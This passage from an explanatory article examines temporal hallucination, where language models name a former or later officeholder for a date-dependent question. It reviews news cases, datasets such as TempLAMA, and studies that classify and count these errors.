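# Temporal hallucination in language models: naming a predecessor or successor instead of the right answer

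## Questions whose answer depends on the date

Temporal hallucination is one name for an error that language models make with facts that change. When asked who held an office, coached a team or owned a company at some date, the model gives the name of a real person or organisation that did so at another date. For example, Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as president of the United States on 20 January 2025. Three days later, as Reuters reported in *Meta seeks urgent fix to AI chatbot's confusion* (2025), Meta's chatbot still answered that "the current president of the United States is Joe Biden". Its next sentence gave the date of Trump's swearing-in. Meta started an emergency procedure to deal with the fault.

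Other chatbots made the same kind of mistake that spring. Journalists at public broadcasters asked several of them "Who is the Pope?" for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. In the last days of May, ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini each named Francis, who had died on 21 April and whose successor, Leo XIV, was already in office. Copilot's answer included the date of Francis's death. *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025), an account by the German broadcaster DW, reports another outdated answer, which named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken over. Newer chatbots still have this problem. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact on ten weeks of daily questioning, found that leading chatbots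 "sometimes presented outdated information as current".

The cause is unclear in cases like these. ChatGPT and Copilot attached web pages to their answers about the Pope, so the old name may have come from a page or from the model itself. ChatGPT linked to a page on the site of the Finnish broadcaster Yle and to the Wikipedia article about Yle, which has nothing to do with the papacy. A model that answers without looking anything up is a simpler case.

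### What a model learns, and where its text stops

A language model learns by predicting words in a very large body of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the predictions fit the text reasonably well. The trained model holds associations between words and names, with no list of facts that anyone could look up or correct. According to *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2025), when a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", it shows that it has stored the fact somewhere in its parameters.

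The capital of France is an easy question because text of almost any age gives the same answer. Text about the American presidency names different people depending on when it was written, and it seldom includes a date. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) found that only about 3.9% of sentences in a large collection of news articles mentioned a year between 2010 and 2018. The articles had publication dates, but training generally ignores these. A model is therefore trained on "LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers" and "LeBron James plays for the Lakers" as conflicting statements, and may end up with low confidence in both. Dhingra and colleagues call this averaging. They also describe a forgetting effect: the web has more recent documents than old ones, so a model may fail to memorise facts that were true only in years with few documents.

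To see how much the missing dates matter, they trained two versions of T5, a Google language model, on the same news from 2010 to 2018. For only one version, they added a label such as "year: 2014" in front of each text. On questions about changing facts, the version with labels scored 28.2 and the other 26.6, a modest gain on a hundred-point measure of word overlap with the right answer. A publication date is only a rough guide to when the events in an article happen, since journalists also write about past and planned events.

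A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. According to Wallat, Jatowt and Anand (2024) in *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models*, the most recent information in OpenAI's text-davinci-003 dates from June 2021. The cutoff is less sharp than a single date suggests, because developers mix collections that end at different times. Alpaca, a small model that Wallat and colleagues also tested, is based on a model whose training text combined several web collections with a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022. When asked what year it was, both text-davinci-003 and Alpaca answered 2021.

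Without a search tool, a model can name someone who took office after its cutoff only by guessing. Guessing that nothing has changed is often sensible. Dhingra and colleagues give the example of Alaska, whose capital will probably be the same in twenty years but whose governor is nearly impossible to predict. Ideally, the model would be more confident about the capital than about the governor.

### From one dated fact to a timeline

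Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. For a fact that holds only for a time they add a start and an end. Ammar Khodja and colleagues use Barack Obama's presidency as their example:

(Barack Obama, president, USA, 20 January 2009, 20 January 2017)

To gather everyone who has held the office, it is more convenient to put the country first, so that the person fills the object's place:

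(USA, president, Barack Obama, 20 January 2009, 20 January 2017)

A timeline lists every object for a fixed subject and relation, with its dates. Each person or organisation on it is a holder. The recent part of the American timeline is as follows.

| Holder | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | 20 January 2009 | 20 January 2017 |
| Donald Trump | 20 January 2017 | 20 January 2021 |
| Joe Biden | 20 January 2021 | 20 January 2025 |
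| Donald Trump | 20 January 2025 | in office |

The same construction works for a football club's coaches or a player's clubs. The answers immediately before and after the correct one are its neighbours. For a question about the US president in 2018, the neighbours are Obama and Biden.

Wrong answers can be classified by comparing them with the timeline. A temporally shifted answer appears in the timeline but is correct for a different time. If the question is who was president in 2018, Biden is a temporally shifted answer. An unmatched answer, such as Mitt Romney, is of the right type but does not appear in the recorded timeline.

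A model can wrongly name either a predecessor or a successor. Dhingra and colleagues give examples of both from the version of T5 trained without year labels. For the chair of the Federal Reserve in 2019, it gave Janet Yellen, which is a predecessor error because Jerome Powell had already replaced her. For the head of the British government in 2011, it gave Theresa May, which is a successor error because David Cameron was prime minister then and May took office five years later.

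Trump appears twice in the table, so a model that names him for 2023 has named both the predecessor and the successor of the right answer. Ammar Khodja and colleagues avoid this difficulty by removing any fact that held in two separate periods. Years in which the presidency changed hands are a second complication. If τ is the period in the question and [a, b] is the period in which the fact held, they call τ correct when it lies wholly inside [a, b] (τ ⊆ [a, b]), incorrect when the two do not overlap (τ ∩ [a, b] = ∅), and transitional otherwise. For Obama's presidency, 2012 is correct, 1998 is incorrect, and 2017 is transitional because he was still president for the first twenty days of January. "Who was president in 2017?" therefore has two defensible answers, and anyone who marks a test has to decide how to score them.

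### Question time, training cutoff and the date of the record

Whether a name is right depends first on the question time, the date the question is about. The answer "Joe Biden" is right for 2023 and premature for 2018. As an answer to "Who is president?" on 23 January 2025, the day of the Reuters test, it was three days out of date.

The training cutoff does not affect whether these answers are correct, but it does affect how to explain the errors. Suppose a model's training data ends in December 2023. In June 2024 it names Biden as the current president and is right, because he is still in office. In March 2025 it gives the same answer and is wrong, because its training data could not have included the change. A model trained on text through mid-2025 might make the same mistake, but missing data could not explain it, since the training text would have covered Trump's return at length.

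The date of the reference record, the list of office holders used to mark the answer, also matters, because records become outdated just as models do. A record from December 2024 shows Biden as the incumbent, so an examiner who relied on it in February 2025 would accept an outdated answer. A record from November 2020 ends with Trump's first term. An examiner using it would mark "Biden" wrong as the president in mid-2021, and even as matching no one on the list, although the answer is correct.

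A more recent handover shows how the right answer can change after a model's training text ends. Full Fact's *Keir Starmer at PMQs* looked back at the British prime minister's claims in July 2026, the week of his last parliamentary question session before leaving office. By 2 December the charity was checking his successor's claims, in *Andy Burnham repeats two incorrect claims during PMQs* (2026). For a model whose training text ends in spring 2026, marked against a record of December 2026, the premiership is a drifted fact because its holder changed between the cutoff and the date of the record. If the record were as old as the model, "Starmer" would be marked correct.

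### How a question refers to time

A question is time-scoped when its correct answer depends on a date, whether stated or implied. *It's High Time* (Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on answering such questions, describes the kinds of wording involved.

An explicit reference gives the date in the question, as in "Who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2020?" The model doesn't have to work out the date, but it still has to connect the year with the right answer.

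A relative reference, such as "last week" or "three years ago", has to be counted from a present date. Wallat and colleagues made questions of this type by rewording explicit ones. In a question about the American president, they changed "in 2018" to "3 years ago", counting from 2021 because the models had given that as the current year. A model that counts from the wrong year can name the wrong president even if it has stored the dates of each presidency correctly. For example, if a user asks in 2024 who was president two years ago, the answer is Biden, who was president in 2022, but a model that counts from 2021 arrives at 2019 and names Trump.

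Implicit references contain neither a date nor an interval. Some use words like "current", "latest" or "recently", while in "Who is the Pope?" only the present tense indicates the time. The question time in these cases is the moment of asking, which a model cannot determine from its training data. Other implicit references point to an event, as in Piryani and colleagues' example, "Who was Prime Minister of the UK when the Berlin Wall fell?" Answering it requires dating the event to 1989 and then finding who held the office that year, Margaret Thatcher. A wrong name could come from an error at either step, and the answer alone is not enough to tell which.

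### Making test questions from Wikidata

To measure the error, researchers need thousands of questions whose answers have known dates. Most of the relevant collections come from Wikidata, a free, volunteer-maintained database in which an entry such as "head of government" can have a start date and an end date. Dhingra and colleagues built the TempLAMA collection this way.

"Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases" builds a set of 50,310 queries for the years 2010 to 2020 from a November 2020 snapshot of Wikidata. It starts with the roughly 482,000 facts that started or ended after 2010 and whose subject and object both had Wikipedia pages. From these it keeps the nine relations with the most subjects that had different objects at different times: sports team, position held, employer, political party, head coach, place of education, chairperson, head of government and owner.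 Each relation has a handwritten sentence with a gap, which is filled in with the relation's 1,000 most frequent subjects to produce one query for each year in which a fact held. For example, the answer to "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___" is Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019.

Each TempLAMA query covers a single year, so many fall in years when one holder replaces another. The scoring is lenient and counts both holders as correct where their periods overlap. Errors and gaps in Wikidata also carry over into the scoring.

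Later researchers have adapted TempLAMA. Wallat and colleagues turned its gapped sentences into ordinary questions, such as "Cristiano Ronaldo played for which team in 2020?" *Dynamic Benchmarking of Masked Language Models on Temporal Concept Drift* (2023) uses TempLAMA's method with 16 relations and divides each year into quarters, which shortens the period in which a question can have two correct answers. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (November 2026) still used TempLAMA, to study how a stated year affects a model's computation. It represents each fact as a quadruple of year, subject, relation and object, and its experiments keep only years with a single recorded answer.

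TempLAMA is a weak test for this error in particular because a model could ignore the year, always give each subject's most common answer, and still do well. *Towards Benchmarking and Improving the Temporal Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that this answer is correct for 70.69% of the dataset's questions. The paper also introduces TempReason, another dataset built from Wikidata, which includes only timelines with at least three facts and goes back to the year 634. One well-known name is therefore less likely to be the right answer whatever the year.

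## Kinds of wrong answer in the first study of the error

Dhingra and colleagues gave examples of a model naming an earlier or later holder, but did not count how often it happened. In a 2024 paper at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, Wallat and colleagues sorted such errors into types and estimated how common each one was. They believed they were the first to examine large language models' knowledge of time. Their names for the types are still useful, but their percentages are harder to interpret than they look.

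The study tested six models on questions about dated facts. None of the models could look anything up. The study focused on text-davinci-003 (175 billion parameters) and Alpaca-7B (7 billion). The final figures also cover red-pajama-7B, an openly available model of Alpaca's size. All three date from 2022 or 2023.

TempLAMA supplied some of the questions. Others came from TemporalQuestions, a set of 1,000 questions that people wrote about major events between 1987 and 2007. The rest came from ArchivalQA, a much larger set that a program generated from *New York Times* articles of the same years. Many ArchivalQA questions concern minor matters, such as "What was Ankara's official aid bill for in 1997?" (The answer is Cyprus.)

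The models did far better on TemporalQuestions, which covers famous events, than on ArchivalQA or TempLAMA. The most generous of the study's four measures uses a program trained to recognise equivalent answers. By that measure, text-davinci-003 was right on 75.6% of TemporalQuestions, 30.5% of ArchivalQA and 29.6% of TempLAMA. Alpaca scored 57.1%, 30.0% and 28.2%.

### Sorting the wrong answers by hand

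Wallat and colleagues first used open coding, a method from qualitative social research, on 100 wrong answers from Alpaca. In open coding, readers name the kinds of thing they find without starting from a fixed list of categories. The researchers then took 100 random wrong answers to ArchivalQA questions from each of two models, Alpaca and text-davinci-003, and assigned each answer to a class.

Nearly half of Alpaca's wrong answers were plausible. The model named the wrong person when the correct answer was a person, or the wrong place when it was a place. Some of these answers were temporally shifted, meaning that they named the predecessor or successor of the correct one. With a sample of only 100, chance alone could move the "nearly half" figure by about ten percentage points in either direction.

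The remaining wrong answers were of four kinds:

- **Expressions of uncertainty**, such as "unknown" or "I do not know".
- **Answers of a different granularity.** If the question was where somebody was born, the model might give the country when the reference answer was a city.
- **Implausible answers**, in which the model repeated the question, wrote something incoherent or named the wrong type of thing.
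- **Faulty reference answers.** Here the mistake was in ArchivalQA, whose makers generated and filtered the questions automatically.

The proportion of answers marked wrong is higher than the proportion of false statements because it includes answers of "unknown", which are not false, and answers that give the right country, which are true.

In the same exercise, text-davinci-003 left many more questions unanswered and produced fewer implausible answers, with a similar number of temporal errors. Wallat and colleagues suggest that it was better calibrated, meaning that it was more likely to decline when it was unsure. This is difficult to judge because the prompt included an instruction to respond "Unknown" to any question that "is nonsense, trickery, or has no clear answer". Alpaca received the same text inside its own instruction format. A model that is better at following instructions might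 decline more often, whether or not it can identify which of its answers are doubtful. Without that instruction, some of the "unknown" answers might have been plausible wrong names.

The researchers also compared questions by their opening word. Both models did much worse on "when" and "how" than on "who", "where", "what" and "which". On "when" questions text-davinci-003 did about as well as Alpaca, although it is 25 times as large. A wrong answer to "when" gives a wrong date rather than a wrong holder, but it suggests that a model can associate two names without having a firm date for the connection.

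ArchivalQA is a poor source for counting predecessors and successors, because it records only one answer to each question and no timeline. When a model gives a wrong name, an annotator has to look up whether that name was right in another year. This is easy for a president but takes much more work for an obscure post, such as deputy chairman of a regional bank. The researchers instead used TempLAMA for their counts, which records the answers for neighbouring years.

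### Four types of temporal error

**Temporal shift** is the type closest to a predecessor or successor error. The model gives an answer from a nearby time. When asked who painted a portrait of George Washington for his wife Martha in 1789, text-davinci-003 named Gilbert Stuart instead of John Ramage, the reference answer. Stuart painted Washington later, in 1795 and 1796.

**Time invariance** means that the model gives the same answer whatever year the question states. Red-pajama-7B named Real Madrid as Cristiano Ronaldo's team for every year, including 2019, when he played for Juventus. Wallat and colleagues attribute this to popularity: the player and the club appear together so often that the association overrides the date. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) gives a political example. Mistral-7B correctly named Nawaz Sharif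 as prime minister of Pakistan in 1992, but it gave the same name for 1970, 1995 and 2010.

**Temporal inertia** is a failure to adopt the most recent change. Alpaca named the New England Patriots as Tom Brady's team in 2020, the year he joined the Tampa Bay Buccaneers after two decades with the Patriots. The idea came from the TempLAMA results, where scores improved for more recent years until 2015 or 2017, depending on the model, and then declined towards 2020. Every model's training text extended beyond 2020, so the training cutoff does not explain the decline. The researchers hypothesized that there was still more text about the older facts than about the newer ones.

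**Referencing errors** come from a wrong understanding of the present date. The study's example is "What state did Tuscany join 162 years ago?" Counting back from 2021 gives 1859. Text-davinci-003 answered "Unknown", but it answered "Italy" when the question stated the year 1859. The reference answer was Italy, though the Kingdom of Italy did not exist until 1861, so the reference answer may be another fault in ArchivalQA. A referencing error need not be a temporally shifted answer, since "Unknown" does not name a state.

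These definitions combine a pattern of answers with an explanation for it. Popularity is a possible cause of time invariance, and an excess of older text is one of inertia. Wallat and colleagues' tests detect only the patterns. A model could repeat one name for every year because that name is popular, or because the model has learned nothing else about the subject.

### What the percentages count

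The researchers measured temporal shift by checking whether the model gave the previous or next holder in TempLAMA examples where the holder changes. They measured inertia as how often a model failed to adapt to the last change in a subject's timeline, and invariance as the proportion of timelines on which the model gave the same answer every year. They measured referencing errors on ArchivalQA as the drop in performance when a relative date such as "3 years ago" replaced the year.

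| Type | What the figure is a percentage of | Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | red-pajama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | Examples where the holder changes | 5.0% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Inertia | Last changes, one for each timeline | 12.7% | 18.8% | 9.2% |
| Invariance | Whole timelines | 21.4% | 62.5% | 66.9% |
| Referencing | The model's own score when the question states the year | 30% | 35% | 11% |

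The figures for how often text-davinci-003 ignores the year and how often it confuses neighbours are not directly comparable. One is a percentage of timelines, each of which can contain eleven questions, and the other is a percentage of individual examples. The first figure is ten times the second, but this does not show that the model ignores the year ten times as often. The errors counted in different rows also overlap, so adding the rows up is meaningless.

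The referencing figure is the relative drop in a model's score when questions use relative dates instead of stating the year, not a proportion of answers. For example, a model that scores 20 out of 100 with stated years and 14 with relative dates has dropped by 30%, though it has lost only six questions in a hundred. On about 27,000 questions, scores fell by 23–30% for Alpaca and 24–35% for text-davinci-003. The table gives the upper end of each range. Arithmetic does not seem to be the main difficulty, since both models could work out what year was four years before 2021 when asked directly.

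Relative dates also caused trouble for later models. In 2025 Wallat and colleagues tested six of them, including GPT-4, and reported losses of between 28% and 50%. They calculated loss differently from the earlier study, by taking the questions that a model answered correctly with the year stated and checking how many it still answered correctly with a relative date. Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, answered 26.3% of questions correctly with the year and 13.2% correctly in both forms, a loss of 50%. This method ignores questions that the model gets right only in the relative form, so it produces a larger loss than comparing total scores would. The figures therefore don't show that models became worse between the two studies. *Temporal Referential Consistency* (2025) extended this kind of testing to French and Romanian as well as English, and also found that models were not consistent enough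 when the reference to time changed.

### One wrong answer, three explanations

An invented example shows how the types overlap. Suppose A holds a post for three years, B for the next four, and C for the four after that. Three models answer "Who held the post in year *n*?" for each of the eleven years.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
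| Correct holder | A | A | A | B | B | B | B | C | C | C | C |
| Unchanging model | B | B | B | B | B | B | B | B | B | B | B |
| Lagging model | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B | C | C | C |
| Stuck model | A | A | A | B | B | B | B | B | B | B | B |

The unchanging model is time-invariant and names B every year, so it is right in four years and wrong in seven. In years 1 to 3 it names the successor too early, and in years 8 to 11 it names the predecessor. The lagging model names all three holders in the right order but makes each change a year late, so it is wrong only in years 4 and 8. The stuck model shows temporal inertia, changing from A to B on time but never changing to C.

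In year 8 all three models answer B when the correct answer is C. This is a predecessor error, but identifying which model made it requires the answers for other years. In year 1 only the unchanging model is wrong, while the other two correctly answer A. In year 9 the lagging model answers C and the stuck model still answers B.

The example also shows why the percentages in the study cannot be added. If the three rows are one model's answers about three different posts, the model gives an unchanging answer on one timeline out of three (33%). By the final year, it has failed to adopt C on two of the three (67%). It names a neighbour in 13 of its 33 answers (39%). These figures add up to 139% because the unchanging timeline counts towards all three.

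The ranking of the models also depends on which years are counted. In the first year of each new holder, years 4 and 8, the lagging model is the worst of the three, because it is wrong both times and each of the others is wrong once. Over all eleven years it is the best, with two errors against four for the stuck model and seven for the unchanging one. Wallat and colleagues do not specify how many years on either side of a change they examined, or how long after the last change a model had to adapt. The lagging model would fail a test of inertia in the new holder's first year but pass one three years later.

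The "last change" may not be recent. A player who moved clubs in 2012 and stayed there until 2020 made his last change eight years before the end of the dataset. If a model still names his old club for 2020, that answer counts towards the inertia figure, even though text about the new club has had plenty of time to accumulate.

*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* uses a stricter design. It includes a subject only if the model answers correctly for at least two years with different holders, which excludes subjects for which the model gives the same answer whatever the year. Most of its experiments compare two questions that differ only in the year, so a change in the model's computation can be attributed to the year.

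### Why the invariance figures may be too high

The largest numbers in the study are for time invariance, at 62.5% of timelines for text-davinci-003 and 66.9% for red-pajama-7B. They are hard to reconcile with the other rows. A model that gives the same name for every year cannot adapt to the last change in a timeline, so if that name is an earlier holder, the timeline should count as inertia. But the inertia figure for red-pajama-7B is 9.2%. If both figures cover the same timelines, then on more than half of them the model gave an unchanging answer that did not count as inertia. It must have named the final holder for every year or given an answer that was wrong for every year.

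The second possibility probably accounts for many cases, since red-pajama-7B answered only 15.7% of TempLAMA questions correctly. A model that names the same wrong club for a little-known footballer in every year counts as time-invariant by this measure. But its error does not come from mixing up periods, because it seems to have learned none of the right answers.

"Unknown" answers raise a similar problem. The researchers invited this answer in their prompt, and text-davinci-003 gave it often on ArchivalQA. If the model answered "Unknown" for every year of a subject, its output never changed. The researchers do not say whether they excluded such cases.

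Wording could have affected Alpaca's much lower figure of 21.4%. Alpaca tended to write longer answers. On TempLAMA, its output contained the correct answer 15.1% of the time but matched it exactly only 3.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% and 16.3% for text-davinci-003. The researchers do not describe how they compared answers. If they compared whole outputs, "He played for the Patriots in 2015" and "He played for the Patriots in 2016" would count as different answers, and Alpaca would look more sensitive to the year than it was.

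Some unchanging answers were correct. Ronaldo played for Real Madrid until 2018, so red-pajama-7B's answer was right for most of the years in TempLAMA. Other timelines may have had only one right answer throughout, in which case a perfect model would never change its answer. Dhingra and colleagues selected subjects with several holders, but in one analysis they separate queries with a single answer across 2010–2020 from queries with more than one.

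Wallat and colleagues added to this problem when they reworded TempLAMA. The original dataset names a team and asks for its coach, as in "___ is the head coach of Real Madrid CF." The reworded template names the coach and asks for the team. They reversed the templates for chairpersons and heads of government in the same way. These three relations account for 13,201 of the 50,310 queries, or about a quarter. One question in the new form would be "David Cameron is the head of the government of which state in 2012?" The answer is the United Kingdom for every year in which Cameron was prime minister, so a model that always gives that answer is right.

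This rewording also limits what the study shows about office-holders. Most of its TempLAMA questions asked about a person's team, employer, position or party. The study did not ask its models who was prime minister or who coached a team in a given year.

Another experiment tested more directly whether the models used the year. The researchers replaced the year in 3,000 ArchivalQA questions with a random one between 1900 and 2021, but still scored the answers against the original reference. Alpaca's performance fell by 40% and text-davinci-003's by 53%, so neither model was ignoring the year. Small changes had much less effect. Shifting the year by three reduced Alpaca's performance by about 10%.

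In this test, text-davinci-003 was more sensitive to the year than Alpaca, while the invariance figures suggest the opposite. The two tests used different questions, and a model may answer "Unknown" when a random year makes a question absurd. Many ArchivalQA questions describe an event that happened only once, so a sensible person might well overlook a wrong date and give the original answer. The experiment cannot establish how often a model ignores the year when the answer depends on it.

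### Checking the published examples

Several of the study's examples are less clear-cut than their labels. One example of temporal shift is the question "Which film won seven Oscars in 1994?" The reference answer is *Schindler's List*, but the model answered *Forrest Gump*, which won its Oscars in 1995.

*Schindler's List* won seven Academy Awards at the March 1994 ceremony, which honoured films released in 1993. *Forrest Gump* was released in 1994 and received its awards at the following year's ceremony. "In 1994" normally means the year of the ceremony, but people also date Oscars by the year of the films. The model may therefore have connected *Forrest Gump* with the right set of awards but taken 1994 as the year of the films, unlike the person who wrote the question. However, *Forrest Gump* won six Oscars, so it is not the right answer to a question about seven Oscars in any year. A question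 about Best Picture, which both films won, would have given a much better example of a successor error.

The tennis example has a more serious problem. Asked who beat Tim Henman at Wimbledon in 2003, Alpaca answered Andy Roddick, but the correct answer is Sébastien Grosjean. Wallat and colleagues classify this as a temporal shift and say Roddick beat Henman the following year.

Tim Henman lost in the 2004 Wimbledon quarter-finals to Mario Ančić of Croatia, not to Roddick, according to China Daily's *Tim Henman goes out with a whimper* (2004). The score was 7–6, 6–4, 6–2. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Roddick won his own quarter-final against Sjeng Schalken of the Netherlands. Roddick then beat Ančić in the next round, as Mail & Guardian's *Roddick crushes Ancic* (2004) reports.

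Roddick did beat Henman later in 2004, by 7–5, 7–6 at the Masters Cup in Houston that November, as Dawn reported. The study's explanation therefore has the right year but the wrong tournament. On a timeline of the players who knocked Henman out of Wimbledon, the name after Grosjean is Ančić. Roddick could count as a neighbour only on a timeline of people who beat Henman anywhere, which would have several names for most years. To decide whether an answer is temporally shifted, one has to vary only the date in the question and keep everything else, including the tournament, the same.

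In the Tom Brady example, Brady left the New England Patriots for Tampa Bay during 2020, so both teams could be acceptable for that year under TempLAMA's lenient scoring. The answer for 2021 would have been a clearer test, but the dataset ends in 2020. The single answer "New England Patriots" also doesn't establish inertia, because a model that named the Patriots for every year would have given the same answer.

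In the study's boxing example of time invariance, the question was who lost the WBA title after refusing to fight Tony Tucker in March 1995, and Alpaca named Mike Tyson instead of George Foreman. Wallat and colleagues attribute the error to Tyson's strong association with boxing, which is a reasonable guess. But the question describes a single event, and changing 1995 to 1990 or 2000 would not produce another question with a different correct answer. The test for invariance cannot be applied to this example because it compares a model's answers across years.

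## Former holders named as current, and the training cutoff

Most of the outdated answers that reach the news name a former officeholder as the current one. A model without a search tool can't avoid this error if the office changed hands after its training cutoff. If the change came before the cutoff, the new name was probably in the training text, so the error was avoidable.

The same model can make both avoidable and unavoidable errors. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, has a stated training cutoff of June 2026, according to *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026). If it names Keir Starmer as British prime minister in December 2026 without looking anything up, the error is unavoidable, because he left office after June. Naming Joe Biden as the American president would be avoidable, since Donald Trump had returned to office 17 months before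 the cutoff.

Training cutoffs are often uncertain. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, found no stated cutoff for models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, *Re-Search* (2026) lists a cutoff of May 2025, based on the company's summary of its training data, but also cites an estimate of July 2025 based on the model's behaviour. A change of officeholder in June 2025 would fall between the two dates. Some models have two cutoffs. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from general text up to September 2025, but the data for its post-training, the stage in which developers tune a model to follow instructions, runs to May 2026.

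### Five categories of answer

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, classify answers by comparing them with both a timeline and the model's cutoff. Their dataset has 1,342 facts about heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners, each with a timeline from an April 2026 copy of Wikidata. It also has 3,511 questions about particular years from 2010 to 2026. The researchers kept only years with one holder throughout, so every question has a single right answer.

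The researchers asked six models the questions. The models had 2 to 9 billion parameters and training cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024, which makes them small and old by the standards of late 2026. The researchers chose models whose internal activity they could examine because they wanted to know whether it contains a sign that a fact has changed.

The five categories are based on the model's answer and whether the fact had changed by April 2026. The examples are from Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with a training cutoff of September 2022.

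| Category | Drifted? | What the model answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | Mark Carney, for the Bank of England in 2014 |
| Anachronism | No | A wrong holder whose term ended before the cutoff | Toshiba, for the owner of Dynabook in 2020 (Sharp) |
| Stale-recall | Yes | A wrong holder whose term ended before the cutoff | Thomas Tuchel, for the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026 (Luis Enrique) |
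| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff, who has since left | Tom Wolf, for the governor of Pennsylvania in 2024 (Josh Shapiro) |
| Confabulation | Yes | A name that matches no recorded holder | Slaven Bilić, for the coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026 (Nikica Jelavić) |

The last label is stronger than the evidence for it. Elbadry and colleagues acknowledge that an answer could also go unmatched because the timeline has a gap or the matching missed a spelling.

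The example used to illustrate the scheme is a team that A coached until 2020, B from 2020 to 2023, and C from 2023 onward. D never coached the team. The question is who coaches it in 2026, and the record is also from 2026.

| Answer | Cutoff in 2022 | Cutoff in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Stale-recall | Anachronism |
| B | Obsolete-current | Anachronism |
| C | Correct, on a drifted fact | Stable-correct |
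| D | Confabulation | None of the five |

C took over before the 2024 cutoff, so A and B are both avoidable errors for a model with that cutoff. A model with the 2022 cutoff can name C only by guessing, or because its training text runs later than its developer stated. For that model, B is the simplest case of an unavoidable error, since it was the most recent name the model could have learned.

Suppose a post passed from A to B before the model's training cutoff, and from B to C after it. If the model answers A, the error is only partly due to the cutoff. The training data could not have included C's appointment, but it could have included B's, so the answer was out of date even at the cutoff. The Paris Saint-Germain answer is an example. Tuchel left around the end of 2020, and two more coaches, Mauricio Pochettino and Christophe Galtier, had taken charge by September 2022. Wolf, by contrast,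 was still governor of Pennsylvania at the cutoff and left four months later.

The two kinds of old name were about equally common. The table below gives the number of wrong answers for drifted facts in each of the three categories. The last column is calculated from these counts.

| Model | Cutoff | Stale-recall | Obsolete-current | Confabulation | Former holders as a share of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
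| Llama-2-7B | Sep 2022 | 190 | 165 | 864 | 29% |
| Mistral-7B | Sep 2023 | 58 | 46 | 395 | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dec 2023 | 76 | 81 | 332 | 32% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Jun 2024 | 18 | 19 | 226 | 14% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Jun 2024 | 71 | 56 | 135 | 48% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Jun 2024 | 41 | 29 | 187 | 27% |

The models named a former holder 850 times, and in 454 of these cases (53%) that holder had already been replaced before the cutoff. The cases are not independent, because the models answered the same questions. Still, missing training text cannot fully explain outdated answers, even on facts that changed after the cutoff. It explains why a model did not name Luis Enrique, but not why it named Tuchel instead of Galtier.

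For every model, more than half of the wrong answers in the table matched nobody on the timeline. When a small model answers incorrectly, it is therefore more likely to give a name that isn't on the timeline than an outdated one, at least on a dataset with many obscure clubs and companies.

The labels also depend on the cutoff being right. Elbadry and colleagues tested this on the facts used for training in a larger version of the dataset with 18 relations. If the cutoff could be off by up to three months in either direction, 93.3% of those facts kept the same label. If it could be off by up to twelve months, 70.9% did, so nearly three in ten facts could count as either drifted or not.

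### Where the scheme puts a successor

These categories compare the named holder's term with the training cutoff rather than with the time the question is about. The difference matters for the dataset's questions about earlier years, but not for the coach example, because that question is about the present and every wrong holder is a predecessor.

The number of anachronisms, which ranges from 130 for Llama-2-7B to 545 for Gemma-2-9B, does not show how often a model named a predecessor, because anachronisms include successor errors too. Suppose a model with a 2024 cutoff is asked who coached a team in 2018, and the right answer is A. If the model names B, who succeeded A and left in 2023, the answer is an anachronism because B left before the cutoff, but it is a successor error. Naming A for 2026 is also an anachronism, but it is a predecessor error.

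With a 2022 cutoff, the answer B for 2018 falls into different categories under the paper's main text and its appendix. Under the main text's definition, the fact has drifted because C had replaced B by 2026, and the answer is obsolete-current because B was in office at the cutoff. The appendix, which describes how the researchers actually assigned the labels, counts a question as drifted only if the right holder's term began after the cutoff. A's term began well before 2022, so the fact has not drifted under this rule, and the answer goes into a sixth category, "stable-confab", although B did coach the team.

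The published rules don't apply when a model with a 2024 cutoff wrongly names C, who is still in office, as the holder in 2018. They cover only holders who left before the cutoff and holders who were in office at the cutoff but have since left. The scheme therefore has no category for the most obvious successor error, giving today's holder for an earlier year.

The stable-confab category is also the largest for all six models, at 46% to 76% of all answers. Most of these must be unmatched answers about facts that had not drifted, but the rules also place some real holders in this category. Elbadry and colleagues use it to train their classifiers and do not analyse it separately, so readers cannot tell from their counts how often the models named a real holder from the wrong time across the whole dataset.

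The stale-recall and obsolete-current counts do not have this problem. Under the appendix's rule, the right holder took office after the training cutoff. Anyone who had left office by the cutoff, or still held it then, is therefore a predecessor, except for people who held a post twice.

### Models that have learned a change and still give the old answer

A cutoff shows only what a model could have learned. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested more directly whether models had learned a change, using a reform that altered thousands of facts on one day. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished its 696 districts and replaced 10,035 wards and communes with 3,321. A ward's old province is therefore the predecessor of its new one, and official tables give the right answers.

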